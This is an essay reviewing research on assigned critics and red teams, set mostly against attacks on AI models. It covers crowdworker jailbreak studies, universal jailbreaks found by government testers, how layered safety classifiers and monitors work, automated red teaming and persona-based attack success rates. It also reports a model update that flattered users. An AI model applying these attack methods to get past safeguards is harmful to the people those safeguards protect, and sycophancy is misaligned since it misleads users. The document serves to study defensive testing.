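A defender of devil's advocacy can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it is more practical. A manager can quickly appoint a critic but can't order someone to disagree sincerely. To build a group around real disagreement, an organisation has to know what people think in advance and be free to choose the members. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a company's board has a fixed membership and makes many decisions, so nobody can rearrange it for each one. They call for substitutes that would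 reproduce the effects of real dissent, and suggest that leaders who invite participation and norms that favour criticism might partly do so.

Real dissenters also have to speak up to be useful, and a junior employee who thinks the plan is a mistake may say nothing in front of three senior colleagues. When dissenters do speak, the discussion takes longer, the group may become less cohesive, and the dissenters can still lose the argument. The Catholic Church created the original office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and removed its traditional role in 1983. It later invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her canonisation. Hitchens was about as genuine a dissenter as the Church could have found, but it decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his critique improved the Church's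 scrutiny anyway, though there is no way to check.

An assigned critic might make it easier for genuine dissenters to speak. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them, and added an AI model to the conversation. In one condition, the model raised its own counterarguments at regular intervals. People found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied. In another, the junior could also privately send the model objections, which it reworded and posted as its own so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from a person. Juniors participated more in this condition, but felt less safe and less satisfied.

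The study measured how people experienced these groups, not how well the groups decided, so it can't show whether artificial dissent works. But it is a reminder that sincerity has drawbacks for the dissenter. It also suggests that a role-player who makes disagreement seem normal can benefit a group even if nobody finds the role-player's own objections very stimulating. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites a separate experiment on predicting risks, in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' decisions under some conditions.

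Coulthart sampled more than 2,000 studies in a review of twelve techniques and found good support for only three, including devil's advocacy. The review also concluded that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. These results don't contradict Nemeth's finding that genuine critics are better than assigned ones.

Alex Edmans defends assigned critics in an essay for Time. Organisers of academic finance conferences assign each paper a discussant, who reads it beforehand and criticises it in front of the author's peers. When Edmans presented as a doctoral student, a leading theorist said that a key ingredient of his paper made no sense. Discussants have good reasons to do the job well, even though they don't take it on because they disagree with the paper. A tough and constructive discussion improves their reputation, and many conferences give an award for the best one. X, Google's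 laboratory for ambitious projects, similarly pays a bonus to employees who find a fatal flaw in their own team's project.

Edmans also says that researchers who expect a discussant look for the holes in their own paper first. Some of a regular critic's value may therefore come before the critic speaks. Nemeth's experiments could not detect this benefit because they measured what people thought after hearing an objection.

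These are examples rather than tests, and Edmans doesn't address Nemeth's experiments. But they show how little Nemeth's advocate, who had a script and a request from the experimenter, resembled a good professional critic. A discussant is also assigned to criticize, but is an expert who has prepared for the job, has a reputation at stake, and can still want to succeed at it.

In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praises an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, for how it checks its decisions to buy stocks. After each decision, someone has to spend several days writing pages on why it is wrong, and then answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get, and contrasts it with ten minutes of playing devil's advocate. The writers at Finchwood are still assigned to argue against a decision the firm has already made. If several days of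 work can bring an assigned critic that close to a real one, part of the gap that Nemeth measured may come from how little work most devil's advocates do. Researchers could test this by comparing an assigned critic who has spent days on a case with a sincere dissenter who has spent just as long.

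## Do findings about arguments apply to attacks on AI systems?

Nemeth's sincere and role-playing dissenters used the same words, so the sincere ones could only have done better because listeners reacted differently. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. A jailbreak doesn't have to change anyone's mind, but dissent works by changing how other people think, and that can easily depend on whether they believe the dissenter means it.

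### A jailbreak works whatever the attacker believes

Suppose a contractor and a would-be poisoner send the same model the same request, disguised as chemistry homework. The model receives identical text, so their intentions don't affect how likely it is to answer or how likely the safety classifiers are to intervene. The two might still get different answers, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

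Apparent sincerity matters because a model's response depends partly on what users say about themselves and their reasons for asking. But an attacker doesn't have to believe a cover story to write a convincing one, and the poisoner who poses as an honest student is also playing a part.

One possible exception is that a model might pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an obviously invented company, and behave more carefully than it would with a real user, a little like Nemeth's listeners treating an objection as an exercise. The test would then make the model look safer than it is. But these signs are in the text or the set-up, so the organisers could remove them by making the test look more like ordinary use, without having to find testers with worse intentions.

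Two attackers who follow the same script make the same attack, so any advantage that motivated attackers have must come from which attacks they think of and how they pursue them. Nemeth's scripts held both constant, so the experiments are very little help in predicting whether contractors will find what criminals find.

### The developer can still dismiss the report

At the end of a test, the red team does have to persuade the developer that something is wrong, and perhaps that the release should wait. This is a form of dissent, and the developer may discount it because finding fault is the red team's job.

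A working jailbreak is harder to dismiss than an objection in a meeting, because the developer can reproduce it. But a manager can accept that the attack worked and still doubt that a real attacker would try it. The tester can only offer an opinion about what a real attacker would do, and Nemeth's results suggest that an opinion may be less persuasive when it comes from someone playing a role.

Interviews with 17 practitioners in China, reported in *Organization Matters*, show how managers can resist a red team. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Leaders were at first amused by the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them for promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Red teams also tended to be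 small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

These managers seem to have worried about cost and delay, and nothing in the interviews suggests that they thought the testers were insincere. Sincere testers can also be overruled, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said beforehand that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days and later described the launch as the wrong call. The testers were sincere, but they had only impressions to set against favourable numbers. They were also checking the model's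 general behaviour rather than attacking it.

So developers sometimes discount what testers tell them, but it is unclear whether role-playing is a major reason. An experiment could test this by giving engineers the same finding, attributed either to a contractor or to a real criminal's logs, and comparing how quickly they fix it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends tracking each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix hasn't caused new problems. An organisation that does this depends less on how convincing its testers are.

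### Similar methods, different knowledge

Motive could still affect an attack in at least four ways. Compared with a contractor, a motivated attacker might choose different targets, keep going longer after failing, break more rules, or define success differently. But attackers also differ in what they know, and the effects of that difference can easily be mistaken for effects of motive.

*Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka et al., 2018) reports interviews with 25 people who look for security flaws in ordinary software. The testers examined programs before release, while the hackers examined them afterwards, often for bug bounties. The two groups described similar processes but got different results. The paper attributes the difference largely to experience, which had given the groups different knowledge of the underlying systems.

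This is some evidence, though not strong, that people don't need a hacker's motives to work the way hackers do. People's accounts of their work can leave out a lot, and these hackers were not criminals. Searching for flaws in a program's code may also be quite different from talking a language model into something. Still, the result suggests that a developer disappointed by its testers should check their knowledge before their motivation.

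### Choice of target

*The Industrial Age of Hacking* adds a target-selection step to Votipka's process, in which the team deliberately chooses the software it will attack. The developer has often made that choice before a hired red team arrives. To choose well, the developer has to guess what real attackers will want, which means predicting what the other side in a conflict will do.

People seem to be bad at predicting the other side's decisions when they only imagine themselves in its position. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked 130 students, including 27 naval postgraduates they counted as experts, to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by thinking about how the people involved would see things. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) compared forecasts for eight conflicts from game theorists, students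 using their own judgement, and students who took on the roles and acted out the conflict together.

In one of Green's conflicts, from 1975, Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates and leaving Iraq short of water. Green disguised the countries, and forecasters chose from a list of possible outcomes, such as Iraq declaring war or Syria releasing more water.

| How people made the forecast | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
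|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 8 or 9 | – | 28% |
| Naval postgraduates imagining the roles | 9 | 101 | 31% |
| Other students imagining the roles | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Game theorists | 8 | 101 | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 8 | 354 | 31% |
| Students acting the conflict out | 8 | 105 | 62% |

The students who acted out the conflicts had no stake in them, yet they were right twice as often as the game theorists. *Role Thinking* gives a similar figure of 60% for acting out all nine conflicts. Accuracy varied a lot, however. Role-players correctly predicted the outcome of the Euphrates dispute 90% of the time, but that of a protest by Dutch artists only 29% of the time. (Only about 5% of the other forecasts in Green's study got the protest right.)

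*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) offers a plausible explanation. Each side's move depends on the other's last one, and it is hard to work through such a sequence in your head. Armstrong also reports that it doesn't matter much who plays the roles, though there is little evidence on this. Both points are encouraging for assigned adversaries who attack a live system with defenders who respond, but less so for a developer who bases the test plan on a meeting about what criminals might try.

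Green and Armstrong's conflicts mostly had two sides, while a public AI model faces thousands of unrelated attackers. Armstrong describes a case with many parties, the mock political conventions at Washington and Lee University. In the years when opinion polls were also available, the conventions and the polls each picked the eventual presidential nominee 8 times out of 12. The role-players in Green's conflicts also didn't have to choose a target, because the description identified the parties and the issue in dispute.

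The instructions given to role-players may matter too. Armstrong cites research in which people behaved quite differently when told to act as themselves than when told to act as the person they represented, and suggests running some sessions each way. A red team could do the same by telling half its members to attack however they like and the other half to attack as a fraudster would. If the two halves go after different things, the developer should be less confident that either has found what a real fraudster would look for.

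Testers who work closely with developers may also pick up their assumptions. One researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* said red teamers who know how a model was trained let that knowledge guide their search for bugs and fall into the developers' "defense trap". A tester at an outsourcing firm said his company recruits especially aggressive users and places them among its professionals. This seems sensible, but the interviews don't show whether these users find anything the professionals miss.

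A better test would measure how much of the misuse recorded after a release fell in areas the red team had been told to examine. Another would give contractors and outsiders the same system with no assigned targets and compare where they looked. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that motivated attackers choose better targets is a reasonable conjecture. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that imagining attackers is a poor way to predict what they will do.

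### Persistence after failure

Most attempts to get past a well-guarded model fail, so it matters who keeps trying for weeks. Psychologists have extensively studied the related question of whether people do better work when they are intrinsically motivated, meaning that they enjoy the work for its own sake.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples with 212,468 people in total. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.26 overall, 0.35 in studies that measured the quality of people's work, and 0.26 in those that measured quantity. If motivation and quality both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that someone who enjoys a task more than most people has about a 61% chance of also doing it better than most. That is a useful advantage, but about 39% of people who enjoy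 the task less than most would still do it better than most.

Cerasoli and colleagues used an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate how well intrinsic motivation and incentives each predict performance when the other is taken into account. Intrinsic motivation predicted quality much better than incentives did, with a weight of 0.35 against 0.06, but incentives were the better predictor of quantity, at 0.33 against 0.24. Running a list of known attacks against a new model is mainly a matter of quantity, while inventing a universal jailbreak seems to depend more on quality. If the results carry over to attacks on AI systems, a bonus of the kind that Clymer and colleagues propose would do more to increase the number of attempts than to produce new ideas.

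These findings may not carry over to attacks on AI systems. Most of the data are correlational, and people may come to enjoy tasks because they are good at them. About two-thirds of the samples come from schools and universities. One study supplies more than half of the participants, and it is so large that it must be among the studies that measured quantity. The correlation was also higher when someone rated performance subjectively (0.39) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.26), and whether a jailbreak works is usually closer to an objective measure.

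Attackers can also be motivated without being intrinsically motivated. A hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun has intrinsic motivation, as does a salaried tester who loves puzzles, but a criminal who finds the work tedious and does it for the money does not. The meta-analysis therefore gives developers a reason to hire people who enjoy breaking things, but no particular reason to think that criminals are better at it. Pay doesn't seem to cancel out the advantage of enjoyment either. The correlation between enjoyment and performance was 0.36 in samples where people received an incentive and 0.27 where they did not.

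Cerasoli and colleagues discuss persistence mainly to help explain their findings. They argue that people who enjoy a task keep at it even after the rewards stop, and cite individual studies in which such people persisted longer and did better. This makes persistence the best supported of the four routes, though the support is indirect. To show that it matters in attacks on AI, researchers would need to record when each attacker gives up and count the serious weaknesses found after the point at which a typical contractor stops.

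If persistence is the main difference between role-played and genuinely motivated attackers, a developer can get some of that persistence by hiring testers for longer, as long as managers don't stop the testing early.

### Willingness to break rules

Some motivated attackers have options that hired testers lack, such as stolen accounts. Nobody knows how many more weaknesses these options help them find.

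None of the three bodies of research measured this. Cerasoli and colleagues warn that unethical behaviour may become more likely as incentives grow and depend more directly on results, but they offer this as advice to employers and did not test it. Armstrong mentions Zimbardo's simulated prison as an example of how realistic role-playing can be. The simulation ended early for fear that a "jailer" would harm a "prisoner". Critics have since found that the organisers coached the guards, so it is poor evidence that merely being assigned a role makes people drop their scruples.

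Researchers could count how often a contractor's rules would have forbidden the decisive step in recorded attacks on AI systems. They could also build a closed copy of a service where testers could use invented identities and throwaway accounts without harming anyone. If the testers found much more there, the developer would learn that its rules had been the obstacle, and could relax them in future tests without looking for testers with criminal motives.

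### What counts as success

Attackers stop when they have what they want, so their idea of success affects what they find. A hobbyist may be satisfied with a screenshot of the model saying something outrageous. A fraudster needs output that fools a victim, and will discard a jailbreak that produces clumsy scam emails. A hired tester may stop once the developer accepts the finding, whether or not a criminal could use it.

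The interviews in *Organization Matters* show that a company's goals can differ greatly from an attacker's. One red teamer said his job was to evaluate how systems and users react, not "just to attack or steal information". Another described the pressure when a virtual try-on app fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, so that regulators would look at someone else. Testers who do everything such a company asks could still miss what a thief would look for.

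There is some evidence that people can adopt an assigned point of view. Armstrong describes a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people made substantially different forecasts from the same data depending on whether they had the role of cost analyst or market analyst. A tester told to make money from a model, rather than to find policy violations, might therefore notice different things. But forecasting is very different from jailbreaking, and the idea that contractors miss weaknesses because they have the wrong goal is still mostly conjecture.

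To test this, several judges could mark the same attack transcripts, some using the developer's definition of success and others judging whether a fraudster could use the result. If the two groups rarely agreed, a red team's success rate would be a poor measure of the danger from fraudsters.

A difference in goals can also favour the assigned adversary. A fraudster who has found one reliable way in has no reason to look for a second, but the developer needs to know about as many as possible and can pay its testers to keep looking.

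## What do people assigned to attack AI systems find?

Testers nearly always find some weakness when a developer invites or pays them to attack a model. The crowdworkers Anthropic hired for an early exercise judged about a third of their attacks successful. By late 2025, experts at the UK AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every system they tested. It is much harder to tell how serious a group's findings are, or how many weaknesses it missed. Both depend on the testers' skill, pay, instructions and access to the system.

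### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its early language models. Of these, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small payments, and 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic didn't know what expertise they had.

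Anthropic gave workers very open instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive and harmful things. Anthropic suggested a few topics but let workers choose their own. It asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one subject per conversation.

Workers wrote a short description of their plan before each attack, then talked to the model, usually for up to four turns. At each turn the model gave two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers twice as many chances to get a harmful answer, and gave Anthropic data for training another model to recognise such answers. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

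Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks this way. Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 by subject, and the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks about lying and cheating worked relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler than the others.

These success rates are rough, because people often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, and different judges could easily have produced different rates from the same conversations. Three reviewers rated each conversation in the sample, and Ganguli and colleagues compared their ratings with the attacker's own using Fleiss's kappa. This statistic is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success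 or failure.

The exercise still showed that assigned adversaries who are cheap to hire and have no known expertise can reveal that a safeguard is weaker than an earlier test suggested. Using a fixed list of prompts, Anthropic had previously found that a model behaved better if it first saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The crowdworkers found this model no harder to attack than one that had seen a single example. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person in conversation.

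### A few workers did most of the attacking

About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else. These figures count attempts, so they don't show whether the most prolific attackers were also the most effective.

The researchers therefore estimated skill separately, using the harmfulness of the answers each worker obtained. Some workers were particularly effective, but adjusting for differences in skill, and for the few workers who made most of the attacks, did not significantly change the main comparisons between models.

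Because skill is uneven, a developer that hires a small team may get no one who is good at attacking models. Suppose one crowdworker in ten is good at it. If the developer picks ten at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them is. With fifty, the chance is about 0.5%. The developer could instead give a large group a short trial and keep the best. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which developers drop contractors who do much worse than their peers.

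It also makes kinds of attackers harder to compare. If ten hobbyists find more than ten contractors do, the reason may be that one of the hobbyists is exceptional. Hobbyists may also be more likely to be exceptional, since people who are bad at jailbreaking probably lose interest.

Something similar may have happened among the crowdworkers. Anyone could stop after one set of five conversations, so the people who made hundreds of attacks chose to continue. Some may have needed the money or liked the work. Ganguli and colleagues report that workers generally enjoyed the task and felt motivated by the mission of making AI less harmful. The workers therefore had some reasons of their own to attack, though not a criminal's. Because the attack data were anonymous, the researchers couldn't examine how the workers' backgrounds affected their success.

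### What the crowdworkers missed

Anthropic staff also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. One was to ask the model to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers also never tried to get harmful computer code, even though the models' training data included some code.

The staff probably found more because they knew the models better, not because they were more malicious. Anthropic also deliberately told the crowdworkers little about what to try, because it wanted them to be creative. Ganguli and colleagues say that mentioning code in the instructions, or recruiting more specialists, might have produced such attacks. The comparison is informal, however, and there is no count of the hours staff spent.

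Pay seems to have affected the results too. Workers on Mechanical Turk got between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not the attacks worked. Some wrote a template for an insulting request and reused it with small changes, which was a quick way to complete more sets. This fits Cerasoli and colleagues' finding that incentives predict the quantity of people's work better than its quality.

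A fraudster has little reason to send a hundred versions of an attack that produces nothing useful. But a developer can remove the crowdworkers' reason to do this without recruiting people who want to commit fraud. It could pay them by the hour, as Anthropic did for the Upwork participants, or give a bonus for each new kind of weakness they find.

Crowdworkers also couldn't always judge what they had found. Some asked the models for instructions on making weapons or drugs. Someone without the relevant training can't tell whether such instructions would work, and Anthropic didn't know which workers had that training. A dangerous answer and a useless one might therefore have received the same score. An attacker would eventually find out by trying the instructions, but a tester shouldn't try them, so the developer needs specialists to assess the answers.

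### How instructions differ

Anthropic's open instructions were one of many possible approaches. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 used human testers, and their instructions varied in thirteen ways. The task descriptions differed in how specifically they named a risk, how long they were, whether they gave examples, and whether they defined harm. The instructions also differed in the expertise testers needed and the system they attacked. Procedures varied in what testers could do, what role they had, how their results were judged, and what format they reported in. The remaining differences were limits on time or number of attempts, whether testers worked simultaneously, and incentives.

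The review lists twelve of the exercises with human testers as offering money and two as relying on other incentives. Payments ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. Some exercises offered prizes or bonuses, and some appealed to people's wish to make AI safer. The exercises differed in so many other ways that comparing their results wouldn't show which incentives work.

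The rules also varied. The cybersecurity professionals were not allowed to take destructive actions but were asked to record where they could have done so. This is a sensible way to learn some of what a criminal might do without letting testers do it. It works less well when the forbidden step comes early in an attack, because the tester has to guess what would have followed.

Other limits had little to do with safety. One exercise capped each message at 30 words, and at least one competition gave no points for attacks that took too many turns. Such limits make results easier to compare, but they can rule out slow or elaborate attacks that a real attacker could use.

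### Testing 45 sets of instructions

To find out how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues had AI models play the attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises, all written for people, and had a model adapt them to physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to people's autonomy. They described each harm at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest instructions might name only physical harm, the middle level would narrow this to loss of life, and the narrowest would add one specific way of causing it.

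The researchers combined five templates, three harms and three levels of detail to make 45 sets of instructions. The attacker model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers tried each attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable responses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
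|---|---|---|
| Description of the risk | Broad | 18.3% |
| | Intermediate | 16.1% |
| | Very specific | 17.3% |
| Examples | Included | 21.7% |
| | Not included | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Not included | 18.7% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |

How precisely the instructions named the risk had little effect overall, but it had larger effects for particular types of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, very specific instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7%. Attacks on the largest target model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when they were based on a broad description of physical harm, but only about 5% of the time with either narrower description.

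Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe physical harm triggered the model's refusals. That is plausible, and it suggests a problem with choosing instructions by success rate. An attacker with a broad assignment can look for something the model will readily say, which may also be less dangerous. The judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so successes of very different severity counted the same, and some of the advantage of broad instructions could have come from easier targets. A developer worried about weapons might learn more from fifty failed attempts to get help with a weapon than from ten successful attempts to get bad advice.

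The evidence for the effect of examples is weaker, though the result looks more impressive. The researchers varied the risk description deliberately, whereas the examples came with the templates. Only two of the five templates included examples, so the comparison is between two groups of templates that also differed in other ways. Anthropic's 2022 template has examples but no definitions of harm, Meta's has definitions but no examples, and one from the UK AI Security Institute has both. If each template contributed about the same number of usable attacks, the averages in the table imply that Anthropic's did about 13 percentage points better than Meta's. The examples may explain that difference, but so may the absence of definitions or something else in the wording.

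The researchers repeated the experiment with a more powerful commercial model as the attacker, and again with it as the target. The main patterns held, which makes it less likely that they were specific to one model.

People may not respond to the instructions as the AI models did. An example might help an inexperienced tester get started but lead an expert to copy it. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. They also didn't vary incentives, which they marked as "not applicable" because the attackers were AI models. The simulation therefore shows that instructions can change what a tester finds, but it provides no evidence on whether wanting to succeed does too.

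### How employers affect the work

Employers give most red teamers their instructions and also decide how experienced the testers are, which products they see and what happens to their findings. The interviews in *Organization Matters* give some idea of who does this work in China, and some of them involved managers who resisted or stopped tests.

The paper reports 17 interviews but gives workplaces for only 15 people. Six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing firms and two were on government projects. They were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. A criminal or hobbyist who has spent three years attacking models would know far more than many of these testers, regardless of motive.

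The interviewers recruited participants through social networks and then referrals, so this group may be younger or less experienced than red teamers in general. But if the group is at all typical, inexperience could explain much of what hired testers miss.

Employers affect coverage by deciding what people test. Twelve of the 15 people worked mainly on models that produce text, eight on image models, and only two on video and two on audio. Two said the scope depended on a client's needs or their organisation's tasks.

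The paper also finds that subtle risks to vulnerable users often go unnoticed until after release, and that companies don't base their testing enough on how people use the product. Even testers who imitate hackers very well could miss these risks, because someone in distress who gets harmful advice from a chatbot isn't attacking it.

*Organization Matters* attributes many of these failures to organisational resistance and inertia. It draws on earlier research suggesting that when nobody can easily tell whether a safety practice works, organisations tend to focus more on procedures and less on the original goal. Red teaming is vulnerable to this because a test that finds little can mean either that the model is safe or that the test was poor, and a manager who wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

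Ganguli and colleagues point out that organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find, since the results can be offensive or embarrassing. The public therefore sees only some of what assigned adversaries discover, and it is hard to know whether the unpublished findings would make these adversaries look better or worse.

### What experts find

The strongest evidence for assigned adversaries comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards. Its first trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. With one of these jailbreaks, a model answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

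This finding is much more serious than most of what the crowdworkers produced. It also shows that people don't need a criminal's motives to break a well-defended model, since the institute's testers do it as their job. These testers differ from the crowdworkers in skill, pay, time and often access, so their record doesn't show which of these matters most. But their record does make it hard to argue that playing a role prevents people from finding severe weaknesses.

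The institute's independence probably helps, because a government tester loses much less than an employee or contractor if a company has to postpone a release. But the institute depends on developers to cooperate, so it isn't completely free of such pressures.

The trends report compares two jailbreaks that sought answers about biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended subjects. One took ten minutes of expert effort and the other took seven hours, about 40 times as long, which suggests that a developer can make a tester's job much harder.

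The two times measure somewhat different things because the first method was already public, so the ten minutes leave out the work of discovering it. The 40-fold difference is a fair estimate of how much more effort this expert team needed, but the two methods weren't equally original discoveries. The ten minutes are also better evidence of how quickly experts can apply public knowledge than of what they could find alone.

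The comparison covers only two systems, and progress elsewhere has been slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute needed about five hours to get a model to help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute's report attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences, and finds little sign that more capable models are safer.

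A comparison of assigned and motivated attackers therefore has to use the same model and the same kind of request. If a hobbyist breaks one model in ten minutes and a government expert needs seven hours to break another, the difference may come entirely from the models. Even on the same model, one attacker could take 30 times as long as another if the first wanted help with biology and the second wanted something less well defended.

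The institute also expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one. This is reasonable, but the test didn't include any novices. Novices also don't need to develop a jailbreak if they can copy a published one.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute's later tests of OpenAI's models focused on hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the universal jailbreak the institute found in GPT-5.5 after six hours worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked because the released system had a configuration problem.

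So the six-hour figure is for a version that OpenAI later changed. An attacker might have needed much longer to break the final version, or might have broken it with a small variation on the same method. Besides finding jailbreaks, tests are useful for checking repairs, and here that check was incomplete.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's July launch, describes several rounds of testing. The institute would report its jailbreaks, OpenAI would improve the system, and the institute would try again. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and the model appeared to remain as capable as before. (Some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its answers become less useful.)

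These results may partly reflect a weaker defence against hacking than against biological misuse. On deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological ones but only 80.6% of the hacking ones. The two sets contained different cases, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the institute's earlier finding that safeguards vary by subject.

### How much the testers could see

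The institute's testers had a lot of help when they attacked GPT-5.6. The model's monitoring system first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking, then passes anything relevant to a slower AI model that reasons about whether to block the answer. An ordinary user might learn only that the system blocked their request.

The institute's testers could read the second model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it was applying. They also saw in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Security specialists call this grey-box access, because testers can see some but not all of the system's internal workings. OpenAI says real attackers wouldn't have the classifiers' labels.

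Feedback of this kind can make a search much shorter. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and someone who learns only whether it has opened may have to try thousands of them. If they also learn which digits are right after each try, they can always open it within ten tries. Jailbreaking a model is much less orderly, but it would still be a mistake to assume that a criminal without such feedback could do the same work in the same few hours.

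The results are also worth taking seriously even though the testers had grey-box access, which is meant to offset outsiders' advantage in people and time. If the testers had needed months, OpenAI would have had good reason to think that outsiders would need even longer. They needed only hours, so the test provides much less reassurance and doesn't show whether an outsider would take days or years.

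Four private red-teaming organisations received similar access, including a special model connection that imitated the real product. They began on June 3, 2026, and worked for more than a month, using human experts and automated methods. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

These organisations had tested OpenAI's models before, and many of their testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next. This gives them an advantage over a contractor who starts from nothing. In this respect they are more like hobbyists who have followed a company's models for years. But, like any testers who work closely with a developer, they may pick up its assumptions. Including some new testers in each round, without briefing them on the company's categories, would be an inexpensive precaution.

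OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its perfect record means that it found at least one universal jailbreak each time. That is little evidence of how many of the system's jailbreaks it found, because a team that finds one new jailbreak per round has the same record whether the system contains five more or five hundred.

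## Can an AI model play the attacker?

Good testers are scarce, and even the best can try only so many attacks in a day. So developers increasingly use AI models to attack other AI models, a practice called automated red teaming.

A tester tells a model that it is an attacker and gives it a goal, such as getting an email assistant to send a message that its user never asked for. The model writes an attack, software tries it on the target, and the model revises it based on the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into proposing attacks, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the search. In one of the paper's attackers, a second model comments on each attempt and scores it from 1 to 10, so an attempt that nearly worked scores higher than one that had no effect. If the only scores were success and failure, the search would be little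 better than random guessing until an attack happened to succeed.

Some developers also train the attacking model, adjusting its internal settings after many attempts so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of attack that worked. It then applies what it learned to new targets, whereas a model that only gets instructions starts from scratch each time.

An AI attacker is the purest case of an assigned adversary, because its goal comes entirely from an instruction or a training signal. Hired testers may also enjoy the work, want a bonus or care about safety. If attackers needed their own reasons to be effective, AI attackers should do badly.

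### Giving the attacker a character

One easy way to imitate a motivated attacker is to describe one and have a model play the part. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Persona Teaming* by adding characters to RainbowPlus, an existing automated method in which a model rewrites a harmful request to fit various types of harm and styles of attack, such as misspelling. In the new version, the model also had to rewrite the request as a particular person would.

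The researchers wrote four characters. Two were "red-teaming experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other conditions, a model invented a new character for each request and kept that character if it seemed to suit the request at least as well as the previous one. Each condition produced about 2,000 attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks, served as the target and judged whether its own answers were unsafe.

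*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six models from three families. The table shows the attack success rates from both papers.

| Character added to RainbowPlus | GPT-4o, 2025 | Average of six models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 26% |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13% |
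| Invented experts | 23% | 22% |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16% |

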